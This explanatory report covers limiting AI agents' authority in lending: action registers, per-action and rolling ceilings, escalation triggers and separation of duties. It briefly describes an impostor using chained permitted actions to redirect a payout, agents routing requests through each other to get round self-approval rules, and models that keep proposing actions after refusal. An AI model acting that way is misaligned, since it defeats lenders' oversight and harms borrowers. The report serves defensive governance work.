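# Risk ceilings and escalation triggers for AI agents in lending and other regulated finance

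## What an AI agent does in a lender and how authority to lend is delegated

Banks and other lenders have begun to use AI agents to help make and manage loans. An AI agent is software, built on a language model or a similar system, that chooses its own steps and acts through other systems. It can open an applicant's bank statements, query a credit bureau or, if it has access to the payments system, send money. The lender must decide the agent's authority, meaning the actions it permits the agent to take, which may be far fewer than those the agent is technically able to take.

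Lenders can limit that authority in three ways. Ceilings cap the money an agent can put at risk in a single action and in total over a period. Escalation triggers are preset conditions, most importantly conflicting evidence, that pause the agent's action and send the case to a person with authority to decide it. The third limit is a ban on changing contract terms, including the rate, fees and repayment schedule.

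### One loan from application to repayment

A hypothetical lender makes unsecured loans to small businesses, and a bakery asks it for $30,000. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, describes the stages of a loan for its examiners in *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management* (2026). The bank underwrites the application, assessing the borrower and the risk, and then makes a credit decision. It closes the loans it approves and administers them until the borrower repays or the bank sells the debt, collects it another way or writes it off. People, software or outside firms can do the work at each stage.

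An agent could act at any of these stages. It might begin by gathering the bakery's tax returns and bank statements and requesting whatever is missing. To assess the application, it compares the stated income with the deposits, runs the lender's credit model and drafts the memo that the decision will be based on. Pricing uses that assessment to set the rate, fees and repayment schedule. Approval commits the lender to the loan. Once the $30,000 is paid out, the lender can undo a mistake only by getting the money back. During servicing, which lasts months or years, the agent answers the bakery's questions, records its payments, notices a missed instalment and proposes a later due date, or grants one itself if nothing prevents it.

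A lender may also split the work among several agents. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) describes a chain in which one agent retrieves the applicant's data, another assesses the risk and a third decides. If the risk agent leaves a material fact about income out of its summary, the deciding agent never receives it and can give a plausible explanation of the decision that omits that fact.

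### Credit models and agents

A credit model produces an estimate. In *CredWise*, Tiwari (2026) built a research prototype around a model that returns a probability of default based on 18 facts about a loan and its borrower, including the amount, annual income and recent delinquencies. Tiwari trained the model on Lending Club loans issued from 2007 to 2016 and tested it on loans issued in 2018. The prototype labels an applicant a predicted default if the probability is 0.23 or higher. Tiwari argues that the probability alone may not be enough for a lending decision, and the prototype leaves that decision to a human reviewer.

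An agent acts on the estimate. Given the bakery's application, it might run the model, look up the lender's policy on food businesses, ask for another month of statements and then approve the loan, and it might take a different route with the next applicant. This opens up ways to fail that no measure of the model's accuracy will catch. An agent can apply the wrong policy to a perfectly good estimate, or pay out the same loan twice. CredWise offers a small example. Its routing component sent 43 of 45 test requests to the right tool, and the two misses are a separate matter from how well the model predicts default. (Regulators have their own definition of a "model", on which the choice of rules depends.)

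### Four degrees of authority

Han distinguishes four degrees of authority that a financial institution can give an agent. In credit they look like this:

| Degree | What the agent does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Assist | Retrieves credit data | A person, working from the file |
| Recommend | Recommends terms | A person, who can reject the recommendation |
| Act with approval | Issues terms that a person has approved | A person, before the agent acts |
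| Act autonomously | Approves, denies or prices the loan | The agent, within the lender's limits |

The agents in every row can run on the same model, but the lender has much more to prove when the agent makes the decision. In Han's example, an agent summarises an applicant's file and a reviewer makes the decision. If that agent is given authority to deny the loan, the lender must be able to explain the denial afterwards and support an audit of it, perhaps six months later. Under US credit law the denial is also an adverse action, so the lender must notify the applicant and either give reasons or tell the applicant of the right to receive them.

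Assigning a degree of autonomy to each action makes more sense than assigning one to the agent as a whole. The bakery's lender could let its agent fetch bank statements on its own but only recommend whether to approve the loan.

### How far lenders now let agents decide

Lenders and the trade press have published much more about AI in the work around credit decisions than about who makes those decisions.

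Deutsche Bank's technology chief, Marie-Jeanne Deverdun, said in October 2026 that AI had cut decision times on some loans to smaller companies from weeks to minutes, in a project that went live in the summer. For some multinational borrowers, the time fell from months to weeks. These are the bank's own figures, and Reuters' *AI cuts some Deutsche Bank corporate loan decisions to minutes* leaves open whether a banker still signs each decision. Customers Bank in Pennsylvania has reported a pilot that closed selected commercial loans in seven days instead of the usual 30 to 60, according to PYMNTS's *Customers Bank Uses AI to Close Commercial Loans in 7 Days* (2026). A bank can close loans faster without giving an agent any authority to approve them.

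Vendors' claims need more caution. PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026) reports that First Internet Bank of Indiana cut the time for compliance reviews of government-backed small-business loans by 87%, from eight to ten hours to under one hour. The figure comes from a case study by the vendor, Bretton AI, and the numbers do not quite agree, since an 87% cut from eight hours leaves slightly more than an hour. Even if the figure is right, the agents review compliance and do not approve loans. More broadly, PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) describes tools that score borrowers and draft loan memos, often at banks that have not updated their own rules. On Han's scale, these tools assist and recommend.

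Surveys give higher numbers, but they do not separately count agents that can approve loans. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) found that 52% of industry respondents were adopting agentic AI, with 29% still piloting it and 23% further along. It also found that 54% were at least piloting some form of AI for credit risk modelling. According to CIO Dive, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reported in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. The 62% figure also covers financial services as a whole, and it is well above the Cambridge report's 23% for firms past the pilot stage.

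The most direct figures on automated decisions are older and come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority. The Stack reported that 2% of AI uses in the survey involved fully autonomous decision-making and a further 55% involved some degree of automated decision-making. The survey covers all of finance and predates most current agents. The two authorities are now updating it, according to the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*.

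None of these sources documents an agent that approves business loans on its own, though some lenders may well run one without publicising it. OCC and Federal Reserve examiners have started asking banks to map their use of AI in lending, and asking about "kill switches" and who has authority to intervene, according to three people familiar with the examinations cited in a June 2026 report carried by CNA. One of the examiners' central concerns is that a system might exceed what it is meant to do or access.

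### How banks delegate lending authority to people

Banks had to deal with employees exceeding their authority long before they had AI agents. A bank's lending policy normally gives each approver a limit, either in dollars or as a percentage of the bank's capital. If the bakery's lender lets a loan officer approve up to $50,000, the officer can decide the bakery's request alone, but a request for $200,000 goes to someone more senior.

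The OCC describes several ways to delegate lending authority and recommends none of them over the others. Individual authority is fast and makes it clear who answers for a loan, but it creates undue risk if the officer's ethics, knowledge or experience fall short. A committee pools knowledge but makes decisions more slowly and weakens accountability. Many banks require higher-level approval for larger loans, and also take into account the borrower's history, the risk rating and any departure from policy. Some add an independent approver, such as a senior credit officer, whose main goal is credit quality rather than sales. The board generally approves any commercial loan large enough to damage the bank if the borrower defaults.

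A policy exception is a loan that the bank approves even though it breaks one of the bank's own rules. If the lender requires two years of trading and the bakery has 18 months, an officer might still argue for the loan. A sound policy states which exceptions are acceptable and how staff must justify, approve and report them. According to the OCC, a large number of exceptions may mean that the bank is taking more risk than it wants or that the policy is too strict, while having none can be a sign that the policy is too loose or too vague to exclude anything.

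Banks already delegate approvals to software. Many use automated processes to sort applications for car loans, credit cards and small-business loans into four groups: automatic approval, automatic decline, recommended approval and recommended decline. The recommended cases generally go to a member of staff. Management approves the criteria beforehand, and an audit trail records the process. An agent with authority to approve loans would take over part of this arrangement, but nobody would have written down its steps in advance.

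### Where the comparison with staff fails

A junior loan officer's limit on a single loan works reasonably well for an agent. But a lender can't assume, as it can with an officer, that the agent will make only so many loans before somebody notices a problem. An officer who handles 20 files a week needs almost a year to get through 1,000, while an agent can do that in a week or less. If the agent misreads one kind of bank statement, the mistake can affect as many applicants as an officer handles in a year before the first borrower misses a payment.

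Twenty officers also make different mistakes. Some are too generous to restaurants and others too harsh, so their errors partly cancel out. Copies of one agent share their errors, and so may agents at different lenders if they rely on the same supplier. US mortgage lenders already rely heavily on shared systems. Han analysed 24.4 million applications filed from 2019 to 2023 in the six largest reporting states and found that two automated underwriting systems accounted for between 77.7% and 90.0% of automated credit decisions each year. More than a third of the lenders sent over 99% of their automated decisions through a single provider. Those systems are not agents, and Han claims only that lenders depend on them, since the data do not show lenders failing together.

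An agent's decisions can also change without any decision by the lender. Han ran 32 invented financial cases through four successive releases of Claude Opus, a language model from Anthropic, with the instructions held constant. The first two releases agreed on every case. The later ones changed the outcome in about three cases, and the affected cases were not the same each time. Rearranging the agents had a larger effect. With a small model held fixed, a single agent and a chain of ten reached the same verdict on only 16 cases. Thirty-two invented cases cannot give an error rate for real lending, but they show that an agent approved once, as a bank approves a new loan officer, may decide differently after an update.

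Limits on loan officers work partly because an officer who exceeds one can lose a bonus, a job or a career. The same threat can't deter an AI agent, so the lender must rely on controls that work without deterrence and must name a person who answers for the agent's decisions. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 38% of regulators said responsibility should fall primarily on the regulated institution when AI goes wrong, compared with 18% of industry respondents and 16% of vendors. Industry respondents and vendors most often preferred to decide responsibility case by case.

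### The example lender and its expected loss

To set limits in money, a lender needs to know what it expects to lose when everything works. The calculation uses three quantities. The probability of default (PD) is the chance that a borrower fails to repay as agreed, here over the life of the loan. Loss given default (LGD) is the share of the outstanding debt that the lender never recovers after a default. Exposure at default (EAD) is the amount outstanding at that moment. Then:

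Expected loss = PD × LGD × EAD

The bakery's lender receives 1,000 applications a week, and its average loan is $30,000. Its borrowers have a 4% chance of defaulting, and the lender loses 60% of the debt in a default because the loans are unsecured. Assume for simplicity that the whole loan is still outstanding at default. The expected loss is then 4% × 60% = 2.4% of the amount lent, or $720 on the average loan. One borrower in 25 defaults and costs the lender $18,000, which the other 24 have to cover through the interest they pay.

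These are round numbers for easy arithmetic, and real ones can be much worse. In the Lending Club data that Tiwari used, the default rate among loans that ended in full repayment or a write-off was 19.7% for loans issued from 2007 to 2016, 23.1% for 2017 and 15.8% for 2018. The estimate of PD can also be badly off. The raw probabilities from Tiwari's model differed from the observed default rates by about 29 percentage points on average, and by about six after recalibration. At an LGD of 60%, a six-point error in PD changes the expected loss by 3.6 points, which is more than the example lender's entire expected loss of 2.4%.

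The lender sets its interest rates to cover the expected loss. Ceilings limit the further loss that a faulty agent could cause, and their formulas start from the same quantities. An unchecked agent that approved every application would commit about $30 million in a week. The loss would exceed 2.4%, because the 4% figure describes borrowers who have passed sound underwriting.

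## Sorting the agent's actions into permitted, escalated and forbidden

Before the lender sets any amounts, it needs to list everything its agent can do and decide whether each action is permitted, escalated or forbidden. A ceiling on lending does not stop an agent from emailing the bakery's tax return to the wrong address. The agent may take a permitted action by itself, but it must hold an escalated action until a person decides. It cannot take a forbidden action, even if a staff member tells it to. The list and these decisions are the lender's action register.

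### Building the register

The lender should start from the systems the agent connects to, because a job description will miss things the agent can do but isn't meant to. For the bakery's lender, those systems might be the loan ledger, a credit bureau, a bank-statement service, the payments system and email. For each one, staff look up the login or key the agent uses and list every operation it allows. The list may not match the lender's policy. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft whose lead author is a former acting head of the OCC, gives the example of a policy that specifies read-only access for an agent whose credential also lets it write. The register should record what the credential allows until the lender removes the extra access.

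Staff then break each operation down into actions. A single "update customer" operation might change the bakery's phone number or the bank account that receives its loan, and the lender will want to treat those differently. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) handles this problem in its register of 536 tools that agents can call by giving each tool the class of its most serious effect. A rule can lower the class for a narrowly described use, but the description has to state what makes that use safe. Beginning with SELECT, the usual command for reading data, doesn't make a database query safe, because the query may run functions that do more than read.

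Suppliers often label their own tools as read-only or destructive, but a lender should check those labels before copying them into its register. Waghmare and Sufi could compare labels with their own classes for 481 tools. The label and class differed for 118 of them, and in 33 of those cases the label implied the lower risk. Their own classes are also drafts. When one of them reviewed a sample with AI suggestions, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched their register, and 67 were stricter. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who could see a change and who could reverse it, so each entry needs a written reason as well as a class.

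The register also has to cover what the agent can get done through others. If it can ask a payments agent to send money, sending money is one of its actions, even if it has no login to the payments system. Hsu and colleagues accept that institutions with legacy systems may struggle to list every tool an agent can use, and they recommend close scrutiny of any agent whose owner can't produce the list. The bakery's lender could avoid much of this difficulty by giving the agent a new login that reaches only a few operations.

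### Five tests for each action

Guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) relates the risk of an agent's actions to their scope, their reversibility and the agent's autonomy. A lender can make this more specific by asking how much harm a mistake could do, who would bear that harm, whether anyone could reverse the mistake, how soon it would show, and whether the law requires a person to make the decision.

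The harm from an error depends on how often the agent repeats it as well as on the amount. Wrongly waiving one $40 late fee hardly matters, but an agent that does so for 5,000 borrowers has given up $200,000.

Reversibility is easy to overestimate. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Somebody must have a full record of that state, whoever took the action must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. The bakery's $30,000 payout meets only the first. To get the money back, the lender needs the cooperation of the bakery or its bank, and the bakery may already have spent it on an oven. Reversing a change can also destroy newer work. In their tests with text files, restoring a saved copy erased another person's later edit in all eight cases where there was one. A lender that restored yesterday's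 copy of the bakery's account would likewise lose a payment recorded this morning.

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades agents' actions partly by whether they affect anyone besides the user. This distinction matters a great deal in lending because the lender chose to take credit risk and charges interest for it, while an applicant never agreed to bear the consequences of the lender's software errors. The expected-loss formula counts only the lender's losses, so it leaves out the harm to an applicant who is wrongly refused.

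If the agent pays out a loan twice, the lender will probably notice soon, when it next reconciles its accounts. But a bad approval usually stays hidden until the borrower misses a payment, and the example lender would receive more than 4,000 further applications before the first monthly instalment fell due.

An action's category can depend on the legal test alone. If borrowers have a legal right to a human decision or review, the lender can't let the agent finish the case without one. Other laws allow automation but impose duties. For example, a US lender may automate a refusal if it meets the notice requirements for adverse actions.

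A good result on one test shouldn't cancel out a bad one on another. Loan approval does badly on two tests, since the lender can't easily reverse a payout and a bad approval may take months to show. The lender can therefore reasonably permit the agent to approve loans only below a ceiling. The forbidden class is for actions the lender never wants the agent to handle, either because one careless approval would do too much damage or because staff can easily do the job themselves.

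### Two filters on the agent's authority

Researchers at Santander AI Lab, part of the Spanish banking group, have expressed the three classes as sets. De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, start with D, the set of all the actions open to the agent. A "constitutional filter", C_F, removes the actions that the institution prohibits in all circumstances and leaves a smaller set, D′. An "authority filter", A_F, then keeps only what the agent has authority to do at that moment, given its role and the risk of the situation. They call the remainder the effective decision space, or EDS:

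EDS = A_F(C_F(D))

The agent can take any action in the EDS on its own. It escalates actions that are in D′ but outside the EDS to a person. Actions outside D′ are forbidden, no matter who authorises them.

Suppose the lender's agent can technically approve the bakery's $30,000 loan, approve a $200,000 loan and move a borrower's due date. The constitutional filter removes the due-date change because it would alter the contract. The authority filter keeps the $30,000 approval and drops the $200,000 one, which goes to a person because it exceeds the agent's ceiling. If the bakery's bank statements then turn out to contradict its tax return, the authority filter drops the $30,000 approval too. A person now has to decide, even though the agent can still technically approve the loan and the lender doesn't prohibit it.

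The lender's register therefore needs conditions as well as classes. In the paper's minimum version, an "authority matrix" specifies the permitted actions by agent, workflow, tool, type of data and jurisdiction. Every upgrade to an agent's authority needs documented human approval, however well it has behaved, but a violation can trigger an immediate downgrade. The agent's own reasoning should play no part in granting authority. This is the central principle of *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026), which accepts only the record of the fixed control's decision, not the model's rationale, as the explanation of why an action went ahead.

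De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose an architecture but do not report deploying it. They state that the paper is not evidence that Santander uses such systems. Their two simulations cover other parts of the design, so they leave it to future trials to test whether the filters reduce violations with acceptable trade-offs. They also assume that every important action passes through the checks, and an action that bypasses them would escape both filters.

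### A register for the example lender

The table applies the tests to ten actions. It assumes that the lender also offers credit lines and that the credit line agreement already lets the lender raise or cut the limit.

| Action | Who bears the cost of a mistake | Can the lender reverse it? | When a mistake would show | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an applicant's bank statements | Applicant, if the data leaks | It can't recall leaked data | At the next check of access logs | Permitted |
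| Answer a borrower's question | Borrower who relies on the answer | Only by sending a correction | When the borrower complains | Permitted for facts in the loan record, otherwise escalated |
| Approve a loan | Lender, and a borrower who can't afford it | Easily only before payout | After months | Permitted up to the ceiling |
| Refuse a loan | Applicant | It can reopen the case but not give back the time | Possibly never | Escalated, except under fixed eligibility rules |
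| Raise a credit limit | Lender, and a borrower who can't afford it | Only the part not yet drawn | After months | Permitted up to the ceiling |
| Cut a credit limit | Borrower | It can restore the limit but not undo a missed payroll | Within days | Escalated |
| Waive a late fee | Lender | Only by charging the borrower again | At the next account review | Escalated |
| Pay a loan into a new account | Borrower and lender | Rarely, once the recipient withdraws the money | When the borrower asks where the money is | Escalated |
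| Grant a payment holiday | Lender and borrower | Only with the borrower's agreement | At a later due date | Forbidden |
| Change its own permissions | Anyone the agent deals with | Yes, but not what the agent did in the meantime | Perhaps only after misuse | Forbidden |

Some of these actions are hard to classify. A person confirms that a fee waiver is a one-off because, although the lender could permit waivers based on the money alone, a waiver comes close to changing the fee that the borrower agreed to. A payment holiday changes the repayment schedule, which is a contract term, so the agent is forbidden to grant one. It passes the bakery's request to a servicing officer, who can grant it under their own login. If the bakery's contract already entitled it to skip one payment a year, the lender could permit the agent to process that request, since the agent would only be applying the contract.

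Other designs are much stricter. Hsu and colleagues describe an agent that investigates possible money laundering in retail accounts. It can read, analyse, draft and recommend, but it can't close a case, contact a customer or freeze an account. A freeze can leave an innocent customer unable to pay the rent, even though it might look like the cautious option.

### Why refusing a loan isn't automatically safe

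Refusing the bakery's application protects the lender's money, but if the bakery is sound, it loses a loan it should have had, and perhaps the oven or the lease that depended on it. The lender may never find out, because a mistaken refusal doesn't lead to missed payments the way a mistaken approval does. If the lender judges its agent by defaults alone, the agent will look better the more often it refuses.

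Wrongful refusals can also fall mainly on one group without breaking any rule that applies to individual decisions. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues simulated 200 credit-decision components that assessed two groups of applicants with identical true creditworthiness. One group had sparse credit records, so the components' estimates for it were less certain. The components marked applicants down for uncertainty, increasingly heavily as the simulation went on. Each component passed its own equal-treatment check throughout, but the gap between the groups' approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points. Adding a monitor that tracked the overall gap and restricted the worst components kept the gap at about 5 points.

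The simulation was deliberately stylised. Its components followed simple formulas instead of using language models, and its monitor measured the gap without error, so the results can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in real lending. They do show that a lender can check every refusal separately and still miss the pattern across them.

Sending every refusal to a person would be expensive. If the example lender refused 400 of its 1,000 weekly applications, it would need 20 officers to review them at 20 files each a week, though checking a refusal the agent has prepared should take less time than working through a new file. The exception in the table reduces the load by letting the agent refuse an applicant when a single verifiable fact settles the matter, such as a business address in a state where the lender has no licence. A refusal that depends on a judgement about credit risk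 still goes to a person.

### When permitted steps combine into harm

Under the register above, the agent must escalate any payout to a new account to a person. Suppose the lender also permits the agent to update a borrower's bank details and to pay approved loans into the account on file. An impostor who has broken into the bakery's email asks the agent to replace the bakery's bank details with the impostor's own. The agent does so, then pays the $30,000 to the impostor. Both actions are permitted, and the rule about new accounts doesn't apply because the impostor's account is already on file when the agent makes the payment.

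*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar sequence, in which a customer-service agent reads an account and then updates the payee. The danger is harder to spot when several agents share the work. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, one agent retrieves data, another constructs a transaction and a third submits it, so the system can do what none of its agents can do alone. They would record the combined action as a separate entry and test the system as a whole.

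Goujon (2026) points out in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, a conceptual book that was not peer reviewed, that actions authorised one at a time can still work against or amplify each other. One agent might raise the bakery's credit limit to cover a slow month while another approves a new loan based on the old limit. Together they could lend the bakery more than it can afford, even though each decision looked sound and no attacker was involved.

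Accountants have long dealt with this kind of problem through separation of duties, dividing a sensitive task so that nobody controls all of it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) traces the principle from accounting to the security controls published by the US standards agency NIST, and then to AI agents. For the bakery's lender, it means that whoever changes bank details can't also release money to the new account. The agent can still pay approved loans, but the lender moves "update bank details" into the escalated class. A member of staff then calls the bakery on a number that was on file before the request arrived.

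Giving the second duty to a person, or to a fixed software check that the agent can't influence, is safer than giving it to another agent. According to an analysis the paper cites, agents can get around the rule that no one may approve their own request by routing requests through each other.

The lender can also make a permission depend on what the agent has already done in the same session. Waghmare and Sufi tested such a rule on recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. Once the agent had read data, any action that could send information out required approval unless the destination was on an approved list. The rule would have stopped all 29 successful attacks in which the researchers could identify the harmful action, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it added only nine approval requests to the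 1,895 that the simpler rule generated. But all 11 extra catches depended on treating web pages as a possible source of exposure, and the researchers did not rerun the agent to see what it would have done after being stopped.

A combination can also develop over time. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that a workflow can outlast the conditions under which somebody approved an action. If an officer approves the bakery's payout on Monday and the bank details change on Tuesday, the approval shouldn't carry over to the new account. The approval should name the account and the amount, and lapse if either changes.

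### Actions missing from the register

An obvious objection to any fixed list is that nobody can foresee everything an agent might do, particularly one that chooses its own steps. The standard reply is to refuse unlisted actions by default. Waghmare and Sufi treat a tool as irreversible if neither their register nor a trusted label classifies it, and Goujon's design rejects any action that fails a check. A gap in the register then causes delay instead of an unexpected loss. (Refusing an action means that the software doesn't carry it out. The bakery's loan application stays open.)

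*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a different default, which is to block prohibited actions, allow low-risk ones and send everything else to a person. This leaves fewer borrowers stuck when they ask for something unusual. But the paper warns of approval fatigue, where people who see too many requests start to approve them by reflex. Approving an unlisted action by reflex is risky because nobody has yet applied the tests to it.

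The lender can get most of the benefit of both by refusing the action and handing the case to staff. If a flood closes the bakery and the agent attempts something outside the register, the software blocks and logs the attempt, and a member of staff takes over under their own authority. The register's owner regularly reviews the blocked attempts and decides which actions to add. Goujon similarly relies on escalation to make up for what the rules exclude, and on human review to keep old rules from becoming bottlenecks.

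The default offers much less protection when the agent uses a listed action in an unexpected way. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) criticises fixed policies for checking only whether an action is permitted, and not whether it makes sense given the user's request and what the agent has already done. Its design can block a normally permitted action that doesn't fit the context, and it suspends the action when the context is ambiguous or contradictory.

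Replies to borrowers are the hardest case of this kind for the bakery's lender. The agent could write "you can skip November's payment" without calling any forbidden operation, and the bakery might rely on it. The table therefore permits only replies that report facts from the loan record, such as a balance or a due date. Such narrow entries make the register longer and harder to maintain, so the lender should use them mainly for actions that let the agent make a promise or move money.

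## Setting the amounts an agent may commit

The action register permits the agent to approve loans and raise credit limits up to a ceiling, which the bakery's lender must now set. A limit on each loan prevents a single ruinous approval, but the lender also needs a second ceiling because an agent can stay within the first and still make hundreds of bad loans.

### The per-action and rolling ceilings

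Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, give a formula for each ceiling. Every action a has a magnitude v(a), normally in money. The per-action ceiling, κ (kappa), is the largest amount the agent may commit in one action without a person's approval. The agent may act alone only if:

v(a) ≤ κ

The rolling ceiling, K, is the largest total the agent may commit over a stated period, Δ (delta), however small each action is. At any time t:

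Σ v(a) ≤ K, adding up every action a between t − Δ and t

Suppose κ is $50,000, the limit the lender gives a loan officer, and K is $11.9 million over five working days. The agent can approve the bakery's $30,000 loan, but a person has to decide a request for $60,000. If the agent has committed $11.88 million in the past five working days, the bakery's application also goes to a person, because the loan would bring the total to $11.91 million.

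In Aldridge and Krawciw's design, any action above κ goes to a human approver, because automatic refusal and automatic approval can both do harm. An agent that breaches K cannot act alone until staff have reviewed it. Aldridge and Krawciw wrote the formulas for customer-facing agents that issue refunds or adjust credit limits, and their worked examples test other controls, so the case for using the ceilings in lending rests on the reasoning behind them.

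A simulation supports limiting the total that agents can commit together. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) modelled 50 purchasing agents at a company willing to risk $250,000 in a day. Each agent had its own limits on the size and frequency of its orders. When a price alert prompted them all to buy at once, every order was within those limits, but the company's exposure averaged 2.4 times its tolerance and exceeded it in all 300 runs. Checking a shared budget before each order kept exposure within the tolerance in every run.

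The period has to roll forward continuously. If K reset every Monday, a faulty agent could lend $11.9 million on Friday and the same again on Monday.

### Why confidence can't replace a ceiling

A confidence threshold, which lets the agent approve any loan it is sufficiently sure about, can help a lender choose which cases a person should see, but it doesn't limit the damage from a mistake. Aldridge and Krawciw give the example of an agent that confidently reads an ambiguous request as permission for something the customer never wanted. If the bakery asks what a higher credit limit would cost and the agent confidently takes this as a request for one, the threshold won't catch the error.

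A confidence threshold can't replace the rolling ceiling either, because it applies to each loan separately and doesn't limit the total. An agent that misreads one bank's statements may be as confident about the three-hundredth as about the first, so all of those loans could pass.

### Who sets the numbers

The agent's developers have a reason to want it to handle more loans. Aldridge and Krawciw therefore recommend that someone independent of the developers set and review the ceilings, and that the lender keep a record of each version of the ceilings. They also recommend lower ceilings for agents that act with less supervision or whose actions are harder to reverse.

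At the bakery's lender, the board could decide how much it is willing to lose to a fault. Credit risk staff would turn that amount into ceilings, and a named credit officer would be accountable for them. The developers would supply evidence of how quickly they can find and stop a fault, but wouldn't have the final say on whether that evidence is good enough.

The owner should also review the ceilings whenever the lender changes the agent's underlying model, because a ceiling that worked well for one model may be too high for its replacement. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) proposes a system that prices each action and charges it against a reserve of capital. In tests on a live database, the system prevented losses at low reserves with all three models tried. But the models differed in how often they kept proposing actions after a refusal, and in how much of their authority they used when the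 reserve was larger.

### From tolerated loss to a rolling ceiling

Suppose the board will accept $1.5 million of extra losses before staff find a fault and stop it. If the lender approves 600 of its 1,000 weekly applications, it lends $18 million a week and expects to lose 2.4% of that, or $432,000. The $1.5 million therefore equals about three and a half weeks of expected losses.

Credit risk staff then have to estimate how bad the loans would be. Imagine that an update makes the agent overlook applicants' existing debts, so that 25% of its borrowers default instead of 4%. The lender still loses 60% of the debt in a default. The excess loss rate, meaning the extra loss per dollar lent, is:

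(25% − 4%) × 60% = 12.6%

Only the increase in defaults enters the calculation, because the lender's interest rates already cover the other 4%. The ceiling follows:

Rolling ceiling = tolerated loss ÷ excess loss rate = $1.5 million ÷ 0.126 ≈ $11.9 million

That is about 397 loans of average size. The ceiling has to cover the same length of time that staff need to find and stop the fault, so if they need five working days, it applies to any five working days. If they took ten days instead, the agent could lend $23.8 million in that time and the extra loss would be $3 million.

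The five days must include the time it takes to stop the agent as well as the time it takes to spot the problem. To test whether a person can step in soon enough, Kurz, Alidemi and Schmidt (2026), in *Accountable AI Delegation in Banking*, add up the time needed to detect an event, notify someone, assess the event and stop the action. If a lender notices a fault on day three but takes four more days to switch the agent off, its $11.9 million must cover seven days.

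The lender also can't meet a five-day target by watching for missed payments, since the first instalment isn't due for a month. If a missed payment were the first sign of a fault, the $11.9 million would have to cover at least four weeks of lending, which allows about 99 loans a week. To find faults sooner, staff could reassess a sample of each day's approvals from the original documents. They would then need to plant known faults to show that the sample is large enough to reveal one within days.

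The delay also rules out letting the agent lend freely and shutting it down once losses reach $1.5 million. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested a circuit breaker of this kind. It stopped the agents at 1.03 times the tolerance when losses were known instantly, but at 2.2 times when the delay was as long as the burst of buying, and defaults take far longer than that to show.

Because 12.6% is an average, even a correctly calculated ceiling leaves roughly a 50% chance that the fault costs more than $1.5 million. A lower ceiling reduces that chance. If all the loans are for $30,000 and borrowers default independently, a ceiling of about $10 million gives a 95% chance of staying within the tolerated loss. Borrowers don't default independently in a recession, so the ceiling should be lower still.

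The per-action ceiling helps keep actual losses close to the average. Without it, the agent could commit the whole $11.9 million to four loans of nearly $3 million each. At a 25% default rate, there is about a one-in-four chance that at least two of them default, and two defaults would cost the lender about $3.6 million.

### When scenarios give different ceilings

Now suppose the fault lets in applicants with stolen identities who never intend to repay, and the lender loses 90% of their balances. The excess loss rate is 90% − 2.4% = 87.6%, which gives a ceiling of only $1.7 million.

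| Fault | Excess loss rate | Ceiling over five working days | Average loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default rises from 4% to 25% | 12.6% | $11.9 million | 397 |
| Every loan is fraudulent | 87.6% | $1.7 million | 57 |
| One loan in ten is fraudulent | 8.8% | $17.1 million | 571 |

A gap this wide can arise without anyone making a mistake. In *Insuring Every Action*, the reserve needed varied 22-fold across four test environments and was larger where the most serious actions were harder to undo.

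Averaging the first two ceilings would be a poor compromise, because the resulting $6.8 million ceiling would still expose the lender to about $6 million of fraud. The lower ceiling is safe, but the agent could then make fewer than 60 of the lender's usual 600 approvals.

The lender should first question the assumption that every loan is fraudulent. If only one loan in ten is, the fraud ceiling exceeds the credit ceiling, as the table's last row shows. But that share could rise fast, because criminals who find a gap have a strong incentive to submit many applications. I would be reluctant to rely on a low share unless a separate check limits it.

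The lender can also apply a lower ceiling only where the fraud is likely. Fraudsters with stolen identities mostly apply as new customers, so the lender could set one ceiling for first-time borrowers and a higher one for businesses it already knows. It can't use $1.7 million and $11.9 million, because both faults might occur in the same week, and Kurz and colleagues require losses that can arise together to appear in one scenario. If the lender allots half of the $1.5 million to each fault, the ceilings become about $860,000 for new borrowers and $5.95 million for existing ones. A lender with few repeat customers would gain little from this.

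Stopping fraud sooner may help more. If staff could find and stop it within a day, the $1.7 million limit would apply to each day, allowing about $8.6 million over five days. Holding every payout for a day would give staff time to check identities before the money leaves the lender.

The tolerated loss may also differ between scenarios. If the board is counting on insurance to pay $1 million of the $1.5 million, and the policy covers only fraud, the lender has $500,000 to absorb the loss in the credit scenario, and the ceiling drops to about $4 million. Kurz and colleagues require the bank to check each scenario against the money available for it. When they pooled the money for all scenarios instead, the check passed 69 of 576 constructed cases in which the bank could not have met the losses.

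### What counts towards the total

The lender must decide what v(a) measures, because the formulas don't define it. The lender should count the full credit line when the agent grants it, and the full increase when the agent raises an existing limit. Suppose the agent grants the bakery a $50,000 line and the bakery draws $10,000. If the lender counted only money lent, this would use up just $10,000 of the ceiling, but the bakery could draw the other $40,000 after staff have found the fault.

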